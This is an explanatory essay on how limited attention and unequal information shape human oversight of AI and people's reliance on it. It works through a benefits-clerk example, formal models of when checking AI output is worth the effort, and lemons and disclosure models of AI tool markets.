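# How limited attention and unequal information shape human oversight of AI and reliance on it

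## Limited attention, unequal information and what they mean for AI oversight

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by a person who can usually change what the system does or what follows from its output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it in much the same way, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Two ideas from economics help explain when it works. Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of time, information and computing power, which lead people to settle for options that are good enough. Information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows something relevant that another does not. People who supervise AI systems tend to face both, because they have little time to check and know less about the system than the company that built it.

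Suppose a clerk in a benefits office approves decisions that an AI system drafts. Late in the afternoon, the fortieth draft of the day recommends refusing a claim because the household's income is over the limit. The draft is wrong because the system counted a one-off back payment as monthly income, but the clerk approves it.

The clerk may have left the bank statement unopened, though it was two clicks away, because the first thirty-nine drafts had been fine and opening every statement would have kept her at her desk until nine. Checking was not worth the effort, or did not seem to be. Or she may have had no statement to open and not known that the system handles back payments badly, although the developer's test results showed it. Or she may have had the statement on her screen and misread it. In each case the family loses its benefit and a log of approvals would look the same, but the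 remedies differ. More time per file helps a clerk who skipped the check, but not one who had no statement. A clerk who misread the statement may need training or a clearer display.

### Bounded rationality and scarce attention

Mid-twentieth-century economic theory assumed an "economic man" with ample knowledge of his options, stable preferences and the skill to calculate the best option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon wanted to replace him with a decision-maker whose information and computing capacity a real organism could have. The phrase "bounded rationality" followed in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Simon acknowledged that he was drawing on common experience because psychologists did not yet know enough about how people decide. But he saw no evidence that people perform the calculations of the classical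 theory in choices of any complexity.

One of Simon's examples is a house sale. The owner decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and he must take or refuse each before he sees the next, so he takes the first that reaches his figure. This is satisficing, which means stopping at the first option that meets an aspiration level, or threshold for what is good enough. It can greatly reduce the number of options to examine. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. By looking only for lines that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried.

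A reviewer who satisfices also has a stopping rule, and what triggers it matters a lot. If the clerk's rule is "stop when the draft reads like the work of a competent colleague", a fluent draft will pass even if its figures are wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn against mistaking polish for reliability in the output of large language models.

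Skipping a check is not always foolish. The statistician Leonard Savage, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Strict theory tells him to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The time, effort or money that a person needs to find out whether an AI output is right is its verification cost, and sometimes that cost exceeds anything the check could save. For this reason it helps to keep decision quality, the value of the final decision alone, apart from the effort that went into reaching it. A reviewer can lower decision quality and still have spent her time sensibly. (Sensibly for whom is another matter. The clerk saves the minutes and the family bears the loss.)

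Simon later turned from the limits of decision-makers to the amount of information they receive. In a 1971 essay, excerpted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he observed that information consumes its recipients' attention, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the reader. Simon used to suggest that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the cost of reading it. The same calculation is useful for AI drafts, because a system can write forty decisions in a minute but people still need as long as ever to read them.

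According to rational inattention, a more recent theory, people choose how much to find out by weighing the value of information against the effort of attending to it. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, trace the theory to work by the economist Christopher Sims in 2003. It is distinctive in assuming that any information is available but takes effort to process. People cannot avoid every mistake, but they can choose which mistakes to guard against. They will attend more closely when the stakes are higher and when they are less sure of the answer beforehand. If attention takes enough effort, or the prior belief is strong enough, they may consider only a single action. So a clerk who approves everything need not be lazy or confused, because after a long run of apparently good drafts, approving without reading may be the best policy given what she knows.

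Many economists treat a boundedly rational person as someone who maximises under extra constraints, and they are satisfied if she behaves *as if* she had solved that problem. Simon wanted to know the procedure she actually follows, including where her search begins and what stops it. Knowing the procedure helps predict how the clerk will respond to changes in her work. If she is responding to the effort of checking and the stakes, an easier check or a heavier penalty for errors should change what she does. Neither may do much if she is following a habit she formed over the first thirty-nine drafts, at least until something breaks that habit.

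### Hidden quality, hidden effort

Limited attention would be a problem even if everyone had access to the same facts, but people usually do not. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives the everyday examples of a borrower who knows more than the lender about his own creditworthiness and a car seller who knows more than the buyer about the car's quality.

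Economists distinguish two forms of the problem by when it arises. Adverse selection arises before a choice, when quality is hidden, as when a buyer cannot tell a good AI system from a bad one. In the extreme case, which George Akerlof called the "market for lemons", good products leave the market because buyers will not pay what they are worth. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) adapts that theory to AI tools. Moral hazard arises after an agreement, when one side's effort is hidden. It requires a conflict of interests and an action that the other side cannot fully observe. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) explains this with the example of a driver who becomes careless once he has full insurance.

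The pricing of language models illustrates moral hazard. Providers commonly charge by the token, a chunk of text that may be a word or part of one. The provider observes the whole process of generation, while the customer sees only the text and the bill. The same text can correspond to different numbers of tokens, which makes overcharging hard to detect. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Damascus", which a model might generate as two tokens and a dishonest provider might report as four. The customer would read the same word and pay double. The paper demonstrates an incentive and an opportunity to cheat, but doesn't show that any provider does so. It also finds that greater openness is a weak defence. Even for a provider that has to reveal the model's probabilities for each next token, the researchers built an efficient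 algorithm that finds longer, plausible-looking tokenisations. They prefer charging by the character, which removes the motive to misreport tokens and the need for customers to check for it.

The clerk also has information that her manager lacks. The manager can count forty approvals in the log but can't tell whether anyone read the files.

The quality of some goods stays hidden even after use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for these in 1973, distinguishing them from search goods, which buyers can judge before purchase, and experience goods, which buyers can judge by using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists: The Economics of Credence Goods*, begin by advising car owners to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. A mechanic who has to produce the old part cannot bill for a replacement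 he never made, and an owner who knows something about cars can see whether the part needed replacing. Most owners don't know enough to tell, so even when the car runs again, they do not know whether an adjustment would have done instead of a new engine. The paper counts software among the prime examples of credence goods, along with medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city, and notes that buyers may not even be able to tell afterwards which quality they received.

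There is some evidence that sellers exploit this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than physicians and their families to have one of seven major operations. Physicians may differ from their patients in health or in willingness to have surgery, so the figure does not prove fraud, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

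Much AI output resembles a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. A crash shows the user that code is faulty, but an office may never learn that it wrongly refused a claim if the claimant does not appeal. This should cast some doubt on the clerk's view that the first thirty-nine drafts "had been fine", because that view rested on nobody having complained.

### Who knows what

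Knowledge about an AI system is scattered among several parties rather than held by the developer alone.

| Party | Often knows | Often does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: builds the AI system | Training methods, test results, known failures | The cases, local rules and workloads that the system will meet |
| Deployer: puts the system to work | Caseload, staffing, contract terms, complaints | What the developer's tests left out; how closely staff read the output |
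| User: works with the output | The file at hand; how carefully she checked it | The system's error rate on files of this kind |
| Person affected by the decision | Her own circumstances | Whether an AI system took part, and on what grounds |

An overseer is a person whose task is to check, approve, correct or stop an AI system. The overseer is often also the user, as with the clerk. In her case, the claimant holds the most useful fact, that the back payment was a one-off.

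The people who supply or regulate an AI system may also lack knowledge about it. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a case study of language technology in emergency settings, describes vendors who do not necessarily understand how their product works, and engineers who can easily assume that a model "works" because a company like Microsoft or Meta has released it. Regulators often lack the expertise to judge, and a few powerful companies dominate their view of the research. A single case study cannot establish how common these problems are, but it suggests that concealment is only part of the problem, since vendors cannot disclose what they never understood. Some information is also missing for everyone rather than unequally held, for example when nobody has tested the system on back payments.

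An account of who knows what should also include the model, although "knows" may be the wrong verb for it. Its input may include pages that the clerk never opened, and the computation behind a draft may contain information that the draft omits. The provider can observe steps in that process which, as Artola Velasco and colleagues stress, the user never sees. An overseer may therefore lack information that the system she supervises contains, and may have little evidence besides the system's own output.

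### Reliance, trust and two much-used labels

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI system's output, whereas trust is an attitude towards the system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A clerk with a quota may approve drafts from a system she thinks poorly of, so a questionnaire about her trust would be a bad guide to what she does.

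Overreliance is following AI output when one's own judgment or a check would have done better, and underreliance is rejecting the output when following it would have done better. Studies often use a simpler rule, also given by Raees and Papangelis, that accepting incorrect advice is overreliance and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. This rule is easier to score, but it counts the clerk as overreliant even when neither she nor any check available to her could have caught the error.

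Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term both to people who overlook a problem because the system did not flag it and to people who act on wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to resist relying on an algorithm even when it has been shown to outperform human judgment. Its opposite, algorithm appreciation, is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when the same advice comes from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) treats both aversion and appreciation as dependent on context.

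Terms like automation bias name patterns in what people do but don't explain them. Saying that a clerk approved a bad draft because of automation bias leaves the reason for the approval unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two different reasons why people follow incorrect automated advice: they miss the cues that signal an error, or they think the system's judgment is better than their own. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered an explanation in 2010. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes their work, people skip independent checks because of how they allocate attention, and do so most under cognitive load. Unlike the label alone, this is a claim about causes that evidence could count against.

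The same goes for aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared samples from the United States Military Academy and the general public, coded rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. The rate was about 45% in both samples, and aversion was significantly more common than automation bias. But the coding cannot distinguish between participants who rejected correct advice because they disliked algorithms, because they had no way of knowing how accurate this one was, or because they felt sure of their own answer.

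### When both limits bind

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to do the job. They treat attention as part of self-control, and give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Since they consider every condition necessary, having more of one cannot make up for lacking another.

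Suppose the developer of the clerk's system publishes a sixty-page report with a paragraph about back payments on page 41. This formally removes the information asymmetry, but a clerk with four minutes per file will not read the report, and trying to would leave her less time for the claims. Simon thought an information system relieves the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces. By that standard, a one-line warning on the drafts that involve back payments would be more useful than the report.

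Now suppose the office halves her caseload, giving her eight minutes per file, but her screen still shows only the draft and an approval button. She can read the draft twice, but she will still not find the back payment because the screen does not show the bank statement.

Unequal information also affects how much attention the reviewer decides to give the drafts. Whether a check is worth her time depends on how often the drafts are wrong, and the developer may have better evidence about that than she does. If she believes that one draft in a thousand contains an error when the true figure is one in twenty, she will check too little, even if she weighs her time carefully. Her manager cannot see this, only forty approvals and no complaints, so he concludes that the drafts are good and raises the quota to fifty.

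## Formal models of when checking AI output is worth the effort

To predict what the clerk will do once her quota rises to fifty, we need to know how much time and effort a check takes, how bad the consequences of a mistake are for her, and how often the drafts are wrong. Formal models assign numbers to these quantities and calculate her best choice. They show which failures of oversight would occur even among careful people who knew exactly how accurate the AI was, but they are not evidence of how real clerks behave.

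### Accepting an answer or redoing the work

The simplest model comes from Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*. A person sees the AI's answer and the system's confidence in it, then either accepts the answer or solves the task herself. A correct final answer earns her a reward γ and a wrong one costs her a penalty β. Solving the task costs her effort λ whether or not she gets it right. Let P<sub>AI</sub> be the probability that the AI's answer is right and P<sub>H</sub> the probability that hers would be. Accepting is then worth

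P<sub>AI</sub>γ − (1 − P<sub>AI</sub>)β = P<sub>AI</sub>(γ + β) − β

to her, and solving is worth

P<sub>H</sub>γ − (1 − P<sub>H</sub>)β − λ = P<sub>H</sub>(γ + β) − β − λ.

She accepts when the first amount is at least as large as the second. The −β cancels, and dividing by γ + β leaves the acceptance rule:

accept if P<sub>AI</sub> ≥ P<sub>H</sub> − λ/(γ + β).

When judging for herself takes effort, a person relies on the AI unless her own accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than λ/(γ + β). If it took no effort, she would rely on whichever was more accurate.

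Suppose a user would be right 85% of the time and the AI 80%. The reward for a correct answer is 1, the penalty for a wrong one is 1, and the effort of solving the task herself subtracts 0.15. Avoiding that effort lowers the accuracy she needs from the AI by 0.15/2 = 0.075, from 0.85 to 0.775, so she accepts its answer. Accepting is worth 0.60 to her and solving is worth 0.55. If the penalty rises to 9, the reduction shrinks to 0.15/10 = 0.015 and the AI has to reach 0.835, so she does the task herself.

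With the low penalty, the clerk over-relies on the AI even though she knows her own judgment would have been more accurate. The penalties for five extra mistakes in a hundred tasks matter less to her than the effort of judging all hundred herself. β reflects only her own stakes, so it excludes a family's loss from a wrongly refused claim unless the mistake also has consequences for her.

Holstein and colleagues propose to cancel the head start by paying people a bonus when they solve the task themselves and get it right. The bonus has to equal λ/P<sub>H</sub>, or about 0.18 in the example. To set it, an employer has to know how much effort the task takes and how good the person is at it, and both are hard to observe. The employer also needs a way to tell who did the work. In the researchers' experiment, some participants collected a bonus by entering the AI's answer as their own.

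### Choosing how hard to check

Most reviewers do something between accepting a draft and starting again. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, therefore let a worker choose two things: the probability *d* of handing a task to the AI, and the effort *s* she puts into checking what comes back. Both run from 0 to 1. If she finds an error, she does the task again by hand. With p<sub>w</sub> for her own success rate and p<sub>a</sub> for the AI's, the final result is correct with probability

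(1 − d)p<sub>w</sub> + d p<sub>a</sub> + d(1 − p<sub>a</sub>)φ(s)p<sub>w</sub>.

The three terms cover tasks she does by hand, tasks the AI gets right, and tasks the AI gets wrong but she catches and repairs. The function φ(s) is the chance that effort *s* uncovers an error when there is one. It starts at zero and is concave, so each additional unit of effort raises that chance by less than the one before. She might spot an impossible date in a draft within a minute but need ten to find a miscounted back payment. The model leaves out false alarms, in which a reviewer "corrects" a draft that was right.

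In their worked example, the researchers set φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's skill at checking. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14. She succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The AI costs nothing to run, a full check costs 1, and doing the task by hand costs her C<sub>w</sub>, which ranges from 0 to 5 depending on her efficiency. The researchers chose these values to make the patterns visible and did not estimate them from a workplace.

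The worker ends up in one of three workflows: manual work, unchecked delegation or checked delegation. For a given checking effort, each equal increase in *d*, the share of tasks she delegates, changes her utility by the same amount. So if delegating a tenth of her tasks is better than delegating none, delegating all of them is better still. This all-or-nothing choice turns small differences between workers into large ones.

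Suppose two workers are both poor at checking (α = 0.1). The effort of doing a task by hand reduces the slightly slower worker's payoff by 1.45 and the faster one's by 1.35. Delegating without checking lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, which reduces either worker's payoff by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4. The slower worker therefore delegates everything without checking and gets 65% of her tasks right, while the faster one works by hand and gets 75% right. An employer who looked only at the results might mistake this small difference in speed for a difference in conscientiousness.

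A small difference in checking skill can also cause a jump in delegation. When the burden of manual work is set to 1, a worker with a checking skill of 0.35 does everything by hand, while one with a skill of 0.36 delegates everything and checks with an effort of 0.76. In this example, the change from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual, because checking effort grows from zero as skill improves. The jumps are less abrupt if delegation itself becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, for instance because she has to rearrange her day around the tool. She may then delegate only part of her work.

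### More accurate systems and fewer checks

For a worker who delegates, the best checking effort in the example is

s = √(K/2α) − 1/(2α), with K = (1 − p<sub>a</sub>)(14p<sub>w</sub> − C<sub>w</sub>),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. K is the chance that the AI is wrong multiplied by the net value of repairing an error. A more accurate AI lowers K, so checking has less to offer. The table applies the formula to a worker with a checking skill of 0.5 and a manual cost of 2.5. Only the AI's accuracy varies.

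| AI accuracy | Checking effort | Catch rate | AI errors missed per 100 tasks | Correct final results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.67 | 40% | 21 | 76% |
| 80% | 0.26 | 21% | 16 | 83% |
| 90% | 0 | 0% | 10 | 90% |

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer stops. Here it drops from 40% to zero, but fewer errors get past her because the AI makes fewer, and her results improve. As long as she checks at all, missed errors in this example shrink with the square root of the AI's error rate. Decisions can therefore improve while the catch rate falls, and one has to count the missed errors to know whether they have.

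Sometimes a better AI leads to more missed errors. A worker with a manual cost of 1 and a checking skill of 0.1 works by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time. At 70%, she hands every task to the AI and checks nothing, because the effort saved (1) exceeds the value of the lost accuracy (14 × 0.05 = 0.7). Her success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and missed AI errors rise from 0 to 30 per hundred tasks.

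An all-or-nothing check has a similar effect. Suppose the clerk can check a draft only by opening the bank statement, which takes effort worth 0.5, catches 90% of errors and saves her 8 for each error caught. If 8% of drafts are wrong, checking saves her 0.576 per draft on average, so she checks every draft and misses 8 errors per thousand. If a new version of the system lowers the error rate to 6%, the average saving falls to 0.432, which is less than the effort of checking, so she stops checking and misses all 60 errors per thousand.

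The number of missed errors also depends on the number of tasks. At 80% accuracy, the worker in the table misses 16 errors in a hundred tasks. If the faster system brings her two hundred tasks instead, she will miss 32, more than the 21 she missed before.

### When the worker gains and the institution loses

In this model, having an AI system available can never make the worker worse off, because she can ignore it, but it can make the institution that employs her worse off. Huang and colleagues give the institution larger stakes than the worker's (a gain of 14 from a success and a loss of 12 from a failure) and assume that it bears only 30% of the cost of her effort. They define a worker's quality as the value the institution gets from the workflow she prefers.

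A worker who delegates without checking saves the effort of manual work, C<sub>w</sub>, but loses 1.4 through lower accuracy, so she gains whenever C<sub>w</sub> exceeds 1.4. The institution saves 0.3C<sub>w</sub> and loses 26 × 0.10 = 2.6. Since C<sub>w</sub> is at most 5, the institution saves at most 1.5 and always loses overall. More generally, unchecked delegation benefits the worker and harms the institution when she values the saved effort more than the lost accuracy but the institution values the accuracy more.

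Checked delegation can go wrong in the same way. The worker who switched at a checking skill of 0.36 now gets 74.3% of tasks right, against 75% by hand. She gains about 0.02 and the institution loses about 0.15, so a little extra skill at checking has made her less valuable to the institution. The loss is small and occurs only over a narrow range of skill, since at 0.39 the institution gains from her delegating. People who delegate without checking do more damage in this example.

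Raising the worker's reward for success has mixed effects in the model, because the institution pays for it and some workers hardly change what they do. A reward for checking targets that behavior more directly. A payment of 0.2 per unit of checking effort enlarges the group of workers who check and shrinks the group whose delegation harms the institution. But the institution can pay only for checking it can see, and the clerk's manager can't see it.

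### Paying for information

In the models described so far, a person chooses only how much effort to put in. In rational inattention theory, she also chooses what to look into. In formal versions of the theory, she starts with a probability for each possible state of the world, chooses what evidence to gather, updates her probabilities and then acts.

The usual measure of how much effort the evidence takes her comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible states, measures uncertainty. It is zero when she is sure of the state and greatest when all states are equally likely. The Shannon cost of a piece of evidence is the amount by which she expects it to reduce entropy, multiplied by a factor *k* that reflects how hard attention is for her. She can design any test, including one that rules out one state well but distinguishes the others poorly. She picks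 the test that maximises her expected payoff minus the Shannon cost.

For a yes-or-no question in which a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, she gathers evidence until her confidence in one answer reaches e<sup>1/k</sup>/(1 + e<sup>1/k</sup>), then acts. At *k* = 0.5, this threshold is 88%. Starting at 80% rather than 50% reduces the work she has to do but doesn't change her final accuracy. If she is already more than 88% sure, she acts without gathering evidence. The threshold resembles Simon's aspiration level, except that it is derived by optimisation.

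Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, used this framework to study a machine whose information is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and takes no mental effort to process. They proved that the machine's input never lowers a person's overall accuracy, because the curve relating her final accuracy to her starting belief bends upwards. At *k* = 0.5, the curve is flat at 88% in the middle and climbs to 100% at both ends. A message from the machine can shift her belief in either direction, but the beliefs she might end up with average out to the one she started with. Since the curve bends upwards, her average accuracy across those beliefs is at least as high as her accuracy without the machine. In an extension, they showed that the result still holds when the machine makes errors, as long as the person allows for them correctly.

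A machine can raise a doctor's overall accuracy and still increase one kind of error. Consider a doctor with *k* = 0.5 and a disease that affects one patient in ten. On her own, she is already 90% sure that each patient is healthy, so she treats nobody. She is right 90% of the time, never treats a healthy patient and does no investigating. Now suppose a machine clears 80% of the patients with certainty and leaves the other 20% with even odds of having the disease. She investigates those patients until she is 88% sure of each case. Her accuracy rises to 97.6%, but about 1.2% of all patients now receive treatment they do not need, and she now has cases to investigate. ESMT Berlin's press release on this research, *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human’s workload, too* (2023), links the extra effort above all to time pressure and multitasking.

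This guarantee is compatible with the acceptance rule, under which a person gave up five points of accuracy on what could equally have been a yes-or-no task, because the two models make different assumptions about how effort improves accuracy. Holstein's decision-maker has one method, which takes a fixed amount of effort, and she starts from nothing each time. A rationally inattentive person can gain a little more certainty with a little more effort. If the AI leaves her 80% sure and she wants to be 85% sure, she needs only enough effort to gain the last five points. Opening a bank statement is more like Holstein's case, since opening it partway is not much use, so the guarantee may not hold for the clerk.

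### The doctor who stops testing

Even when effort is perfectly divisible, the guarantee can fail if there are more than two possible states. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, give an example with three. A patient is low-risk with probability 0.3, contraindicated (treatment would do harm) with probability 0.6, or severely ill with probability 0.1. Treatment is worth 1, −3 and 3 in these states, and no treatment is worth 0. Treating everyone would yield 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.2, so without further evidence the doctor would treat no one. Evidence has a Shannon cost with *k* = 1.

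Without AI, she tests, and under her best policy she treats 86% of severe patients, 44% of low-risk patients and 1.4% of contraindicated ones. Decision quality, which leaves out her effort, is 0.364. Subtracting 0.244 for the effort of testing leaves a net benefit of 0.120.

Then she gets a free AI tool that identifies severe patients without error. She treats them at once, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. Each remaining patient is low-risk with probability one third and contraindicated with probability two thirds. Further tests could identify the low-risk patients, but treating one of them correctly is worth only 1, which is too little to justify the tests. So she stops testing and treats none of the remaining patients. Decision quality falls to 0.300, a loss of 17.6%, even though the advice was accurate and her response was the best one for her. Her net benefit rises from 0.120 to 0.300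 because she no longer spends anything on tests.

The loss falls entirely on low-risk patients. The doctor now treats every severe patient and no longer harms patients for whom treatment is contraindicated, which is worth 0.069. But low-risk patients lose treatment that was worth 0.133. They had benefited from tests that were worth running only because some patients might be severely ill.

Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with two states, for any payoffs, any finite set of actions and a broad family of information costs that includes Shannon's. When the only question is whether a patient is severe, advice can make that question easier, and there is no second question to leave unexamined. The loss in the three-state example persists when the numbers change slightly, but a constructed example cannot show how often real clinics resemble it.

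Advice can also redirect attention without ending the search for evidence. Suppose a triage nurse sorts cases into three serious categories and one routine category. Because a correct "routine" label is worth little, she spends her effort telling the serious categories apart. Advice that a case is probably routine makes that label worth using. She then labels most such cases routine with less scrutiny, and some of them are serious. The paper's term for this is attention dilution. In its numerical example, decision quality drops by only 0.6%. Under Shannon costs, the problem cannot arise in such a sorting task with fewer than four categories.

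More informative advice does not reliably improve decisions. In another of the paper's examples, decision quality is 5.36 without AI, falls to 4.42 with a coarse signal and reaches 5.72 only when the AI reveals the state completely, so a developer who improved the signal partway could make decisions worse. Making advice easier to interpret carries a similar risk. In a further example, decision quality is 3.71 when the advice takes so much effort to read that the person ignores it and gathers her own evidence, but 3.47 when reading it takes no effort.

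Under Shannon costs, the advice at least never reduces the decision-maker's net benefit. This result does not hold for every cost function. The researchers replace entropy with a quadratic measure of uncertainty and construct a case in which free advice lowers both decision quality and net benefit.

### Where the premises are weak

All of these models assume that the person knows a lot. The acceptance rule requires her to know her own accuracy and the AI's, and it assumes that the AI's confidence is calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This knowledge limits how much accuracy she loses by accepting the AI's answers. In the first example, she never loses more than 7.5 points, the size of the head start. If the system displays 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, she still accepts and loses 25 points. In an extension of their model, Huang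 and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI delegate more and do more harm to the institution, while workers who underestimate it do more by hand and miss some of the gains. The models also assume that people correctly combine the AI's evidence with their own, which they fail to do if they treat overlapping evidence as independent, an error called correlation neglect.

These quantities are hard to estimate from workplace records. Huang and colleagues illustrate one way to do it with a clinician who read 38 cases both alone and with AI. The diagnosis matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases for the clinician alone, 39.5% for the clinician with AI, and 36.8% for the AI alone. From the difference between the last two figures, they infer that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors. The researchers present this as an illustration rather than a test of the model,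 and the estimate depends on a difference of one case, 15 correct diagnoses against 14.

The burden of effort may also change. If the clerk's λ doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 by late afternoon, the accuracy she demands of the AI in the first example drops from 0.775 to 0.70, and she accepts drafts that she would have redone in the morning. A larger quota has the same effect because time spent on one file leaves less for the others. Huang and colleagues show that a tight time budget can rule out careful checking, or manual work altogether, and so push workers towards delegation. But their model treats each task separately, so it can't account for a worker who loses her skill at a task by delegating it or gets better at checking with practice.

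These models also assume that people optimise. Simon's criticism of classical theory applies with some force here, because the doctor in the three-state example has to find the best of all possible tests before she runs one. Economists can reply that she only needs to behave *as if* she had done so. That defence is weakest near the points where workers switch from one workflow to another. The slower of the two poor checkers gained only 0.05 by delegating, so she would have little incentive to correct a wrong choice, but her employer lost about 2.2 when she delegated.

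### Predictions that differ from a bias account

If automation bias is a tendency to defer to automated output whatever the circumstances, people with that tendency and people who follow the acceptance rule will both approve more AI answers when they are busy, so this behavior does not distinguish them. Raising the penalty for mistakes or making checks easier might. People who follow the rule should then accept answers less often, with the largest drop for answers close to the threshold. A tendency to defer gives no reason to expect that pattern.

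The two accounts also differ on the effect of better information. If people defer because they overrate the AI, telling them its true accuracy should reduce overreliance. Under the acceptance rule, some overreliance remains even when people know the true accuracy, because checking takes effort. Overreliance among well-informed people therefore does not by itself show a bias.

Underreliance is harder to explain with this rule. As long as redoing the AI's work takes effort, the rule requires less accuracy of the AI than of the person, so someone who knows that the AI is at least as accurate as she is should never redo its work. Someone who does redo it must either have another motive, such as fear of blame or a dislike of algorithms, or not know how accurate the AI is compared with her. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) reports research in which the setting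 can keep people from learning whether a machine is more accurate than they are. They may then keep overriding a better machine even if they have no aversion to it.

Habit should affect how quickly checking recovers when the workload falls. If the clerk's quota goes back from fifty to forty and nothing else has changed, an optimiser immediately returns to her earlier level of checking, while someone who has fallen into the habit of approving may continue to check less.

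Final decisions alone reveal little about why a doctor stopped testing. She may treat exactly the same patients whether she stopped because the tests were no longer worth her effort or because she defers to the AI. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that audits also record what people look up, test and verify after they receive the advice. If the doctor drops only the tests that are no longer worth her effort, she is behaving as the model predicts. If she also drops tests that would have been worth it, the effort of testing cannot fully explain her behavior.

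## Formal models of unequal information about AI

Even a clerk who allocates her time perfectly uses a system that her office chose and that its developer understands better than the office does. Economists have long modelled markets and chains of command in which only one side knows the relevant facts, and researchers now apply similar methods to people who work with AI. The outcome depends largely on whether the informed party can prove what it knows and whether it gains by hiding it.

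### Good tools that nobody sells

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know whether their cars are lemons but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. The same reasoning applies to AI tools. Suppose a good tool is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to supply, while a bad one is worth 20 and costs 10. If half the tools are good, buyers will pay at most the average value of 60. Good suppliers cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Buyers work out that only bad tools remain, and the price falls to 20 or less.

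Buyers end up expecting bad tools and getting them, so nobody overpays. But buyers lose the chance to buy a good tool at a price that would have suited both sides, a gain of 30 on each sale. Good suppliers stay in the market if at least 62.5% of tools are good, since the average tool is then worth at least 70. In *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, Autor (2004) works through a car market of the same form, in which good used cars disappear once lemons exceed 40% of the total.

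With many grades of quality, the whole market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, the quality *x* of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners of cars worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer. Because this is less than the buyer would pay at any price, no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

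Unlike a used car, software costs little to copy once it is built, so a developer with a good tool does better selling a copy for 60 than not selling it. The figure of 70 therefore has to include development costs, and the damage comes later, when the developer decides whether to build another good tool.

Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem, such as guarantees, brand names and licences. A good supplier could charge 100 and promise a full refund if the tool proved bad. A bad supplier could not afford to make the same promise, because he would spend 10 to supply the tool and then have to refund the 100. But the promise works only if the buyer can tell afterwards that the tool was bad, which is difficult if its output is a credence good. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, give this as the reason warranties are uncommon for professional services.

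### Why good sellers should speak up

Sellers of good AI tools have a reason to prove their quality. Suppose five tools are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, buyers pay what they expect a tool to be worth, and a free test reveals each tool's value beyond doubt. If every seller stays silent, every tool sells for 60. The seller of the best tool therefore publishes its result. The other four now average 50, so the seller of the second-best tool publishes too. The remaining three average 40, so the seller of the tool worth 60 publishes, and then the seller of the tool worth 40 does the same. The last seller can stay silent, but buyers will infer that its tool is worth 20.

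Economists call this unraveling. Autor describes it as roughly the inverse of the lemons result, because good products drive down the price of bad ones. He illustrates it with a hundred bullfrogs croaking for mates on a moonless night. In the end, every frog croaks except perhaps the one with the highest voice. If the argument held for AI, developers would not have to be legally required to disclose anything. Dranove and Jin list the premises behind the argument, many of which are doubtful for AI.

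Buyers learn nothing from a claim they cannot verify, because the seller of a bad tool can call it "enterprise-grade" as easily as the seller of a good one. Without verifiable claims, the lemons result applies again, and bad tools can drive good ones out of the market.

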